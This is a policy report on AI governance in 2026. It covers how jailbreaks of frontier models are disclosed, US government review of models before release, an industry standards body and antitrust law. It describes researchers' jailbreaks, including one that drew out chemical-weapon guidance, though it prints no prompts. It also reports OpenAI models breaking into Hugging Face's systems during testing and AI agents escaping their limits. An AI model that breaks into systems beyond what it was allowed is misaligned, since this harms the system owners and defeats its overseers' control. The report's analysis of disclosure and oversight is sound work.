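Governments learn about jailbreaks in other ways. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides for a workshop in May, distinguishes continuous sharing among companies and others from the formal notices that a company must send to an authority after an incident. The Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting, and it advises governments against rules under which sharing information accidentally creates a duty to report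 it. This advice is sensible because companies would share less if every warning to a competitor started a legal process, but it also means that five companies could know about a serious jailbreak in a sixth company's model without any official hearing of it.

### The case that disclosure is broken

On August 3, 2026, Rich Barton-Cooper of MATS, an AI safety research non-profit, and Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, argued in AI Frontiers that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks. Both have reported jailbreaks to developers.

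Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI either excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes or had no programme. Google directs people to the feedback tools in its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them, they found a thumbs-down button that gave no acknowledgement and a form for legal complaints that came with a warning that Google might do nothing. Neither had a place to describe a jailbreak technique rather than a single bad answer.

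SpaceXAI, then called xAI, provided an email address for reporting problems with its models. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. The company may have acted on the report without telling him, but FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in a later Grok model, which makes that hard to assume without evidence.

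Even researchers with good contacts have trouble getting developers to fix weaknesses. FAR.AI tests models for several developers before release, and Gleave reports that these developers listen to its findings. But they dispute how severe a jailbreak is, set their own timetable for updating safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act at all.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that companies leave reports unanswered partly because they fear lawsuits. If a company acknowledges a report and somebody later uses the jailbreak to cause harm, the victims' lawyers can use the acknowledgement to show that the company knew of the danger. Legal scholars gave a similar warning in 2024, but there is no direct evidence that this is why any particular report went unanswered. The safety team may instead have been understaffed, and outsiders could not tell which was the reason.

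The essay's strongest evidence is the companies' published terms, which anybody can check. It is less convincing when it claims that researchers outside the bounty programs have nowhere safe to send a biological jailbreak, because Anthropic's security policy provides an email address. But Anthropic doesn't clearly offer people who use that address legal protection, a reply or a date for a fix, so having it makes fairly little difference in practice.

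The two also suggest that Anthropic made its cyber programme more open than its biology bounty because the government had just forced Fable 5 offline, and the timing supports this. Biological information is also more dangerous to publish, which could explain part of the difference, but not why the biology bounty covers jailbreaks that Anthropic has already fixed.

No developer seems to have replied publicly to the essay. Google had already said that disclosure programmes are a poor fit for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

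### How disclosure works for software

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want AI companies to adopt coordinated disclosure, the usual way of handling software flaws. The finder reports a flaw privately to the company that makes the software, then keeps quiet, often for up to 90 days, while the company confirms the flaw and prepares a patch. Once the company releases the patch, either side can publish the details. If the company does nothing, the finder can publish when the time runs out, which gives the company a reason to hurry.

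A neutral coordinator can help when a flaw affects several companies or one of them doesn't respond. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute, has done this since 1988. It takes in reports, contacts the affected companies and arranges a common publication date. Known flaws also get a public number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system. Log4Shell, for example, is CVE-2021-44228, so a hospital can ask its suppliers whether they have fixed that flaw. Jailbreaks have no equally established numbering system, so customers can't easily ask suppliers whether they have fixed a particular one.

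Anthropic follows this kind of process when its own models find flaws in other people's software, and usually gives maintainers, including volunteers who work on free software, a 90-day deadline. But *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* doesn't generally cover flaws that outsiders report to Anthropic. For those, Anthropic's ordinary security policy requires researchers to wait for the company's written confirmation before they tell anyone, and sets no deadline after which they can go ahead without it.

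For the near term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask developers to:

- limit NDAs to full prompts and harmful answers, so that researchers can describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period, and can warn governments and other affected developers at any time;
- publish the rubric they use to grade jailbreaks, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert;
- accept reports all year and for many kinds of harm;
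- share jailbreaks and defences with one another regularly, and publish how much they do so.

The Forum's provisional rating framework, released in the autumn, partly meets the second request for cyber jailbreaks, but it provides no appeal.

Later, they want an independent clearinghouse to handle jailbreaks the way CERT/CC handles software vulnerabilities. A researcher would submit a jailbreak once, and the clearinghouse would check the researcher's identity, grade the finding and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited period of secrecy, it would help the researcher publish, pay a bounty from a fund financed by the developers, and report how long each company took to fix the problem. In July, researchers from six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, released an early version of one part of this system, a tool called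 FLARE-AI that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC. Anthropic has separately promised to take part in the US government's clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

### Where the comparison fails

A programmer can usually remove a software flaw for good by correcting the faulty code, but a jailbreak has no single faulty line to correct. The classifier that Anthropic trained after Amazon's report stopped nearly all attempts with that technique, but a slightly different prompt might have got through more often. So it is unclear when a period of secrecy should end. A clearinghouse would have to decide what share of attempts, and of variations on them, a developer must block before a jailbreak counts as fixed.

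That case partly supports both sides of the dispute with Google. Anthropic blocked one technique in just over two weeks, so a useful repair doesn't have to take long. Making a model resist techniques that nobody has reported yet is much harder, and Google is right that setting a deadline won't achieve it.

Publishing a jailbreak also does less good and more harm than publishing a software flaw. When a flaw becomes public, the people at risk can install the patch or switch off the program. Most of the people at risk from a jailbreak aren't the model's customers, and a water company, for example, can't protect itself by learning which prompt unlocks Grok. But an attacker may be able to copy the prompt and use it immediately, including on models whose developers haven't heard of it. Because a jailbreak may work on other models, Anthropic has a reason to keep even repaired ones secret, but an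 equally good reason to let the finder warn the other developers.

A developer that runs its model on its own machines can update the guardrails for everyone at once, while software companies have to wait for customers to install a patch, and some never do. The developer therefore needs less time between fixing a jailbreak and publishing the details.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal would avoid the worst of these problems by keeping the full prompts secret and publishing only a general description. This is a reasonable compromise, but it weakens the deadline. A software company hurries to release a patch because its customers will be exposed if the details come out first. A developer that misses a deadline for fixing a jailbreak would face only an embarrassing announcement, which may not be enough to make a company act if it already ignores emailed reports.

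The clearinghouse would hold working jailbreaks for most of the leading models, which would make it an attractive target for criminals and foreign spies, so it would need much better security than an ordinary bug-reporting service. It would also depend on the companies it graded to fund its bounties, as contracted red teams depend on developers for their fees. Gleave's organisation tests models for developers and could gain work from such a system, but under the proposal someone else would also grade its findings. CERT/CC would be a host with fewer conflicts of interest, though it would need specialists who can judge whether an answer about a pathogen is dangerous.

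## Government review before release

The US government first got access to unreleased models through agreements with individual companies. On August 29, 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed one with the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would have access to major new models before and after their public release. It would also work with its British counterpart on suggestions for making them safer.

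Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (now SpaceXAI) signed similar agreements on May 5, 2026, a month after Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put fast innovation ahead of guardrails.

Under the agreements described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can test models before and after release, in classified facilities if necessary, and experts from other agencies can take part. Developers often supply versions with some or all guardrails removed. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers decide for themselves whether to change anything as a result, and neither announcement mentions a power to delay a release.

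### The executive order of June 2

President Trump had planned to sign a broader order on May 21 but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*). The signed order allows up to 30 days.

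Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", but must consult several other officials. The order told the NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified benchmark for advanced cyber abilities and set the threshold for covered models. Developers receive the assessments only "as appropriate".

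The benchmark measures only cyber abilities. A model that was dangerous in biology but poor at hacking would fall outside the order, though CAISI could still test it under its agreements with developers. The order gives a consulting role to NIST, CAISI's parent body, but doesn't name CAISI, even though CAISI holds those agreements and has the most experience testing developers' models.

A developer that chooses to take part would go through these steps:

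1. While the model is still in development, the developer asks the government whether it is covered.
2. If it is, the government gets access for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
3. The developer and the government together select "trusted partners" for early access, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.
4. The developer gives the model to those partners, and later to other customers.

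The 30 days come before the partners' access, though many news reports say only that they come before the public release. If the order had applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's partners received on April 7, the government could have had the model from March 8. The order sets no minimum period for the government's access or the partners' access, so a developer could complete both in a few days.

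Under one clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. But the clause limits only that part of the order, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its export control powers to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

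### A clearinghouse for software flaws

The order gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with willing companies and infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them, and prioritize repairs. It deals with flaws that AI models find in other software, not with jailbreaks of the models.

A clearinghouse could ease one of the problems that Project Glasswing exposed. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all scan the same free software, its volunteer maintainers may get three reports of the same flaw. The clearinghouse could combine duplicate reports and send the most urgent ones first. But the maintainers would still need time to write the patches, and the order provides no new money for that. It only directs the budget office to look for existing grants that could support AI tools for detecting flaws, and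 those tools would produce more reports.

The NSA's involvement may also make some companies cautious. The NSA uses software flaws for espionage and also helps defend American systems, and the order doesn't specify whether the agency may keep a flaw secret before the clearinghouse arranges a repair.

A separate provision could help defenders with small budgets. It directs CISA to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

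### The first reviews

The government began influencing releases before it had worked out the procedure. In late June, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the administration's request. McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, cites a report in The Information that Sam Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The order describes the government and the developer choosing partners together, which gives the developer a larger role than Altman's phrase suggests.

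By then, Anthropic's Fable 5 had been offline for two weeks, so OpenAI had a recent example of what could happen when a developer and officials disagreed. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 more widely on July 9. Google also gave the government Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber before announcing it on July 21.

### The unpublished framework

The order set an August 1 deadline for the voluntary framework, which would contain the detailed rules. A White House official said the administration had met the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

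On August 4, officials went through the framework with staff from those three companies, as well as Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller firms. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that it was unclear even then whether the text was final. Officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the framework, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on September 9 that the companies were essentially relying on memory.

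Almost everything outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them. Axios' *Scoop* (August 4, 2026) reports that the framework defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly explain either term. One source told Axios that the government in effect expects companies to recognise such a model when they make one. The classified benchmark should be more exact, but a developer can't decide whether to submit a model based on a threshold it hasn't seen.

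During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment and record who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part. Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took this to mean that a developer's own staff might have to stop using their model while officials examined it. The phrase more likely refers to government employees, because the order requires protection against insider risks when the government has access. Publishing the rules would settle the question, which matters to any developer that uses its unreleased models to write code every day.

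Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This makes the results more relevant to the product customers will get, but leaves less time to fix problems. A review just before release also comes too late to prevent harm during earlier testing. In July, OpenAI models, at least one of them unreleased, broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal testing.

The framework also gives companies no process for reporting such incidents publicly. NIST, the NSA and CISA have since issued ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that escape their limits during training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists notifying the government among the recommended steps.

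### Why it is secret

The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. The White House official told Axios that the administration had no duty to "broadcast" a document just because it was unclassified. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports two other defences of the secrecy: national security and the fact that the framework is still changing.

National security is a good reason to hide the benchmark, because developers who knew the questions could train their models to get whatever score suited them. It is a much weaker reason to hide which officials review a model or what happens when they find a problem. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, made the same distinction to Mitchell. The other defence isn't convincing either, because a document can be public and still change. For example, the Frontier Model Forum published its jailbreak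 ratings as provisional and asked for comments.

Critics have tried to obtain the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, requested a copy and argued that such final agency decisions are public records. On September 1 the non-profit Protect Democracy sued four government bodies for documents about the framework, its legal basis and the companies involved, according to the group's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

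The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The White House does not seem to have published any version by early December.

The framework is nevertheless in use. Altman confirmed that OpenAI had put GPT-6 Astra through the review before its September release and called the process productive, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. Neither he nor the government has said what the reviewers found or whether OpenAI changed anything in response. It is also unclear whether officials have revised the rules since August. That month they told companies that the framework might later cover open-weight models, and Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported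 that officials were still settling the roles of NIST and CISA.

### Smaller and open-weight developers

Developers of open-weight models have complained about the rules and about being kept out of the discussions. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Nvidia, which makes open models as well as chips, was an exception.

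Developers of open models benefit from being left out of the framework because they avoid a month's delay and the cost of dealing with several agencies. But some of them told Nolan that customers may come to prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. A bank choosing between two products might well treat an official review as a sign of quality, although the order does not provide for a certificate and officials may have examined only the model's hacking ability. These developers were also unsure whether they could submit a model if they wanted to.

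The larger problem is that open models have the fewest lasting guardrails. In Anthropic's own tests, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos at writing Chrome exploits. The framework doesn't cover models like this, and a Chinese developer would have little reason to submit one anyway. A source told Axios that companies take part to stay in the US government's "good graces", which matters little to Chinese companies (Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026)).

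American officials can still download and test an open model after its release without the developer's permission, but by then nobody can withdraw it. Including American open models in the review would be useful because officials could raise concerns while the developer could still act on them.

### Promises outside the framework

On June 30 Anthropic promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks, give it new safeguards to test and cooperate more closely on future models. It has also agreed to join the vulnerability clearinghouse. The June order deals with models before release, but outsiders find most jailbreaks afterwards, so the promise to report them fills a gap. That promise binds only Anthropic, which had a strong reason to agree while the government was restricting its most capable models.

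On September 29, Trump and six executives signed a two-page pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred term for AI. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the four layers of control that each company should have:

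- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use, including whether it breaks into other systems;
- an internal team that checks these controls and makes sure the company fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, points out that the text only tells companies what they "should" do, though it adds that turning the measures into law later may make sense. Anthropic and OpenAI had already committed to independent evaluators. The accord was a larger change for the administration, because its officials had distrusted many evaluators for their links to effective altruism, a movement whose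 supporters often favour slowing AI development.

The accord became more specific on December 3, when officials met representatives of the six companies. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31. They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. These dates make it easier to notice if a company does nothing, but the announcement mentions no penalty for missing them.

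The accord asks for a different kind of check from the June order:

| | CAISI's agreements | Review under the June order | The September accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and SpaceXAI | Developers of covered closed models that choose to | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia |
| Who examines the model | CAISI, with experts from other agencies | Officials from several agencies | The company's own team and an outside auditor |
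| When | Before and after release | For up to 30 days before trusted partners get it | During training and use |
| What is public | Summaries of the agreements | The order, but not the framework | The full text |

An auditor under the accord could notice problems during training, which the 30-day review would miss. But the company appears to hire its own auditor, which creates the same conflict of interest that red-team firms have when developers pay them.

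### Is voluntary review really licensing?

Under a licensing system, a company may not sell a product until an authority approves it. The text of the June order rules this out, but Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime".

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that developers can apparently release a model over the government's objections but know they could face legal and financial consequences. Mondaq's legal analysis *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) concludes that taking part in the framework may be close to mandatory in practice, because refusing could damage a company's reputation and invite national security scrutiny.

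Two events in June support this view. Anthropic argued with officials over a jailbreak and received an export control order the same day. Two weeks later, OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Altman said of Astra's review, "But we of course did it", which also suggests that refusing wasn't a serious option, although a company that found the review useful might say the same.

Officials also gain influence by choosing the trusted partners. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that this could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The concern is plausible because the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A security firm that officials exclude could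 fall months behind its competitors.

Supporters of the order answer that it lets the government see a model early but not block its release. In TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026), Victoria Espinel, head of the Business Software Alliance trade group, welcomed the approach as voluntary and phased. The government is not known to have punished any developer for skipping the review. Most developers will never make a covered model, and those that do can release it after 30 days without waiting for a certificate. The export controls on Anthropic came from a separate legal power, which the government could have used without any framework.

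This last argument shows that the framework itself isn't a licence, but it doesn't make refusal much safer. A developer has to consider everything the government could do to it, including issuing another export control order. The review therefore seems to put much of the pressure of licensing on the few companies with the strongest closed models. The claim is weaker for other developers. A developer releasing a covered model against officials' advice would be a clearer test, but no such case has become public since August.

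The arrangement offers developers less protection than an ordinary licence. A licensing authority normally publishes its criteria, gives reasons for a refusal, allows an appeal, and lets companies rely on a licence once granted. Anthropic says it had explicit approval to deploy Fable 5, yet it had to withdraw the model three days after release. The Cato Institute (2026) complained that the framework would withhold the evaluation criteria and the reasoning behind the results from the public. The Brennan Center found no indication of what happens if the 30 days end before officials finish or while the two sides still disagree.

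Congress could settle some of this by law. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier models and make decisions that people can see and question. This would probably involve more formal regulation than the current review, but it could also better protect developers from a sudden order.

### Access in Britain and the European Union

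Britain's AISI also depends on developers' cooperation to test models before release. Its American counterpart, CAISI, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*, an Associated Press report in El Comercio. CAISI has also lost staff and has no permanent director. AISI may therefore examine models more thoroughly than CAISI, though neither can match the NSA's resources and secret intelligence.

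The European Union relies more on legal duties. Its AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators, and its code of practice covers access for outside evaluators.

If the US government reviews a model first and helps choose the next group of users, AISI or an EU agency might have to wait for American agreement before seeing it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner. The EU declined to comment, and Britain didn't respond to Axios' questions.

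## A standards body run by the industry, and competition law

No US federal law specifies how strong a developer's guardrails must be, and the government keeps its review rules secret. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a private body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to write standards for the industry. Because the three are competitors, competition law limits what they can agree on.

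### The plan so far

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, proposed that the United States create an organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before their public release. He expected most of the money to come from industry, because the work would need highly paid specialists and a lot of computing power. On September 15 OpenAI confirmed it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on his idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

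Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. In early December the Authority was still a plan. None of the three companies seems to have announced a launch, a charter or a list of members, and most of what is publicly known about its design comes from unnamed sources.

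Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, the fullest account, reports that the Authority would support outside organisations that test models before release, write guidelines for reporting safety incidents, and set qualifications for independent auditors. It would also define how developers' voluntary commitments should work in practice. This could give words like "significant" a shared meaning across the companies' safety frameworks.

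The planners disagree about whether the Authority should test models itself. Some want it to because they think CAISI has too few resources to test them thoroughly.

They have considered well-known people from both political parties as leaders. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser in the Trump administration, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, were possible chief executives, and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice was on a shortlist for chair. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs the evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Both know the subject well, but Barnes would advise a body that sets the qualifications for organisations like METR, and Christiano has a duty to one of the companies the standards would cover.

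Under the White House accord, six companies have promised to hire outside auditors by December 31, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord also doesn't specify what an auditor must test or who is qualified to do it, according to The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. The Authority could set those requirements, but it would probably do so after its founders had chosen their auditors, and they would have a reason to write qualifications that those auditors meet.

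### How FINRA works

The companies modelled the plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA's members pay for it, but its power comes from federal law. A firm that trades securities for the public generally has to join. FINRA writes rules for its members, inspects their records, and can fine them, suspend them or ban them from the business. A firm can't avoid a penalty by resigning, because it would usually have to stop dealing with the public.

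The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA and has to approve most of its rules. A broker that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington temporarily barred FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that a private body can't constitutionally expel a firm on its own.

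The AI companies also wanted federal oversight at first. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that this version of the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The White House had told the companies to reach agreement within the industry before the government became involved.

| | FINRA | The planned Authority |
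|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most firms that trade securities for the public | Voluntary, with three companies planning it |
| Who approves the rules | The SEC, in most cases | No outside body |
| Inspections | FINRA examines firms and can demand records | Outside testers, and possibly the Authority itself |
| Penalties | Fines, suspensions and bans | None announced |
| Appeals | To the SEC, then to federal courts | None announced |
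| Board | More members from outside the industry than from it | Not announced |
| Funding | Fees and other payments from members | Mostly industry, under Hassabis's proposal |

The plan therefore resembles FINRA mainly in who would write the rules and who would pay. It lacks compulsory membership, public supervision and any announced power to punish. Even a power to fine would be weak without compulsory membership, because a developer that disliked a ruling could leave and release its model anyway. As reported, the Authority would be more like the Frontier Model Forum, which already writes guidance for its members, than like a regulator.

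Even FINRA's powers have limits. Its examiners inspected Bernard Madoff's brokerage but did not discover his fraud, which he ran through an advisory business largely outside FINRA's remit. An AI body that tested models only shortly before release could similarly miss incidents that happen during a company's internal testing, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

### What rivals may agree on

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. It doesn't stop a company from acting alone, so Anthropic could decide by itself to hold back a model for a year or block half of all security questions. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed with each other to do either, they could break the law.

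Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between rivals, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", comparing the harm to competition with the benefits. They usually judge safety standards this way, because common standards can make products better and easier to compare.

Sharing technical warnings is the safest kind of cooperation. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce competition law, issued a statement on cybersecurity. It advised that companies could usually share signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, as long as they didn't exchange prices, customer details or business plans. If Google found a jailbreak that also worked on Claude, warning Anthropic would fit this description well. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal analysis, concludes that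 officials also seem to accept joint testing when it is reasonably necessary for safety.

The risk is greater when companies discuss what they will release and when. A later release means customers have fewer products to choose from in the meantime, which is the kind of harm competition law is supposed to prevent. Three invented rules for the Authority show how the risk grows:

| Invented rule | Likely position under competition law |
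|---|---|
| The Authority publishes a jailbreak test, and each developer decides what to do about its own score | Usually lawful |
| Members promise not to release a model until it passes the test | Uncertain; depends on how objective the test is and whether safety requires the promise |
| Members agree that none of them will release a new model before June | Very hard to defend, even if they are worried about safety |

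Lawyers disagree most about rules like the second. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output in the end. He says the law protects them as "ancillary restraints", which are limits that a wider, lawful project needs in order to work. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, thinks the companies weakened their position by talking about slowing down. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, he suggested they could have presented shared safety procedures as the goal and slower releases as a side effect.

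Good intentions alone don't make an agreement lawful. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that the Sherman Act doesn't allow the defence that competition itself is harmful.

That ruling is a serious problem for a joint slowdown, because the developers' main argument for one is that competition stops any of them from slowing alone. In July senior employees at several AI companies signed a statement describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. That may well be true, but under the 1978 ruling the developers would need to take the argument to Congress rather than a court.

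Companies can also break competition law by agreeing to do too little. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to go beyond the legal minimum. AI developers could be similarly tempted, because strict classifiers annoy customers and each company would find it easier to relax its own if it knew its rivals would do the same. A standard is much safer, legally and in practice, if it sets a minimum and lets any developer do more.

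### What usually protects a standards body

A standards body is in a stronger legal position if competitors can't use it against each other. Since 2004, federal law has given some protection to bodies that are open, balance different interests, follow fair procedures, allow appeals and decide by consensus. Courts must judge their standards work under the rule of reason. A body that has notified the government of its work owes only actual damages if it loses a case, instead of the usual triple damages. But the law protects the organisation, not the companies that take part, so Google or OpenAI could still owe triple damages.

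Opening a standards process to everyone isn't enough to make it balanced, because large companies can afford to send more people. In the early 1980s, a proposed change to an influential American electrical code would have allowed plastic pipes for wiring. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against the change, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel companies weren't immune from a competition lawsuit, even though they had followed the association's rules.

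Mondaq advises AI companies to define a project narrowly, limit the exchange of sensitive information, keep making their own business decisions, and check whether the project shuts anyone out. Objective criteria, such as requiring a model to resist a published set of attacks, help prevent exclusion because they apply equally to every developer. Requiring "adequate" safeguards instead lets a committee of rivals decide who passes.

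If the Authority tested models before release, business plans would be harder to keep secret, because its staff would know what Google was about to launch and roughly when. It could reduce this risk by using independent staff who never pass such details to member companies. Nobody has reported whether the planned body would work this way, or whether companies outside the founding three would have a vote.

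### Whether the companies need a waiver

Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about whether they need special permission to cooperate. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown. He wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI answered that companies didn't have to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. Three days after the essay, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and that he saw no need for a waiver.

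The Justice Department has mostly agreed with OpenAI about the law. In September Stanley Woodward, who leads its antitrust work, suggested that existing rules already leave room for cooperation on safety. He was considering whether to update the 2014 cybersecurity guidance to cover AI, and he offered to meet any developer with a concern. As of September 17 none had asked for a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Attorney General Todd Blanche declined to say whether the three companies would need waivers to work together on security.

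FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October 7 AI companies had nevertheless asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown.

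Many competition lawyers also oppose an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected anonymous answers from experts, most of whom rejected an exemption but would welcome guidance. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. The Authority's founders could ask for one before they launch. They don't seem to have done so, and the department doesn't seem to have updated its 2014 guidance.

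OpenAI's view is convincing for shared tests, warnings and minimum standards, but much less so for an agreement to delay models. Even the kind of waiver Amodei wanted might not be enough to protect such an agreement. An agency can promise not to sue, but only Congress can create an exemption that also stops customers and state governments from suing.

On September 18, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed a proposed class action against OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that an illegal agreement to slow development would make their subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the subscribers accept that each company may slow down by itself. Much of their case relies on the public support that Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis gave Amodei's proposals on the day his essay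 was published.

Public support for an idea is fairly weak evidence of a binding agreement, so the plaintiffs will probably need more. A written rule from the Authority about when members may release models would give future plaintiffs a much better case.

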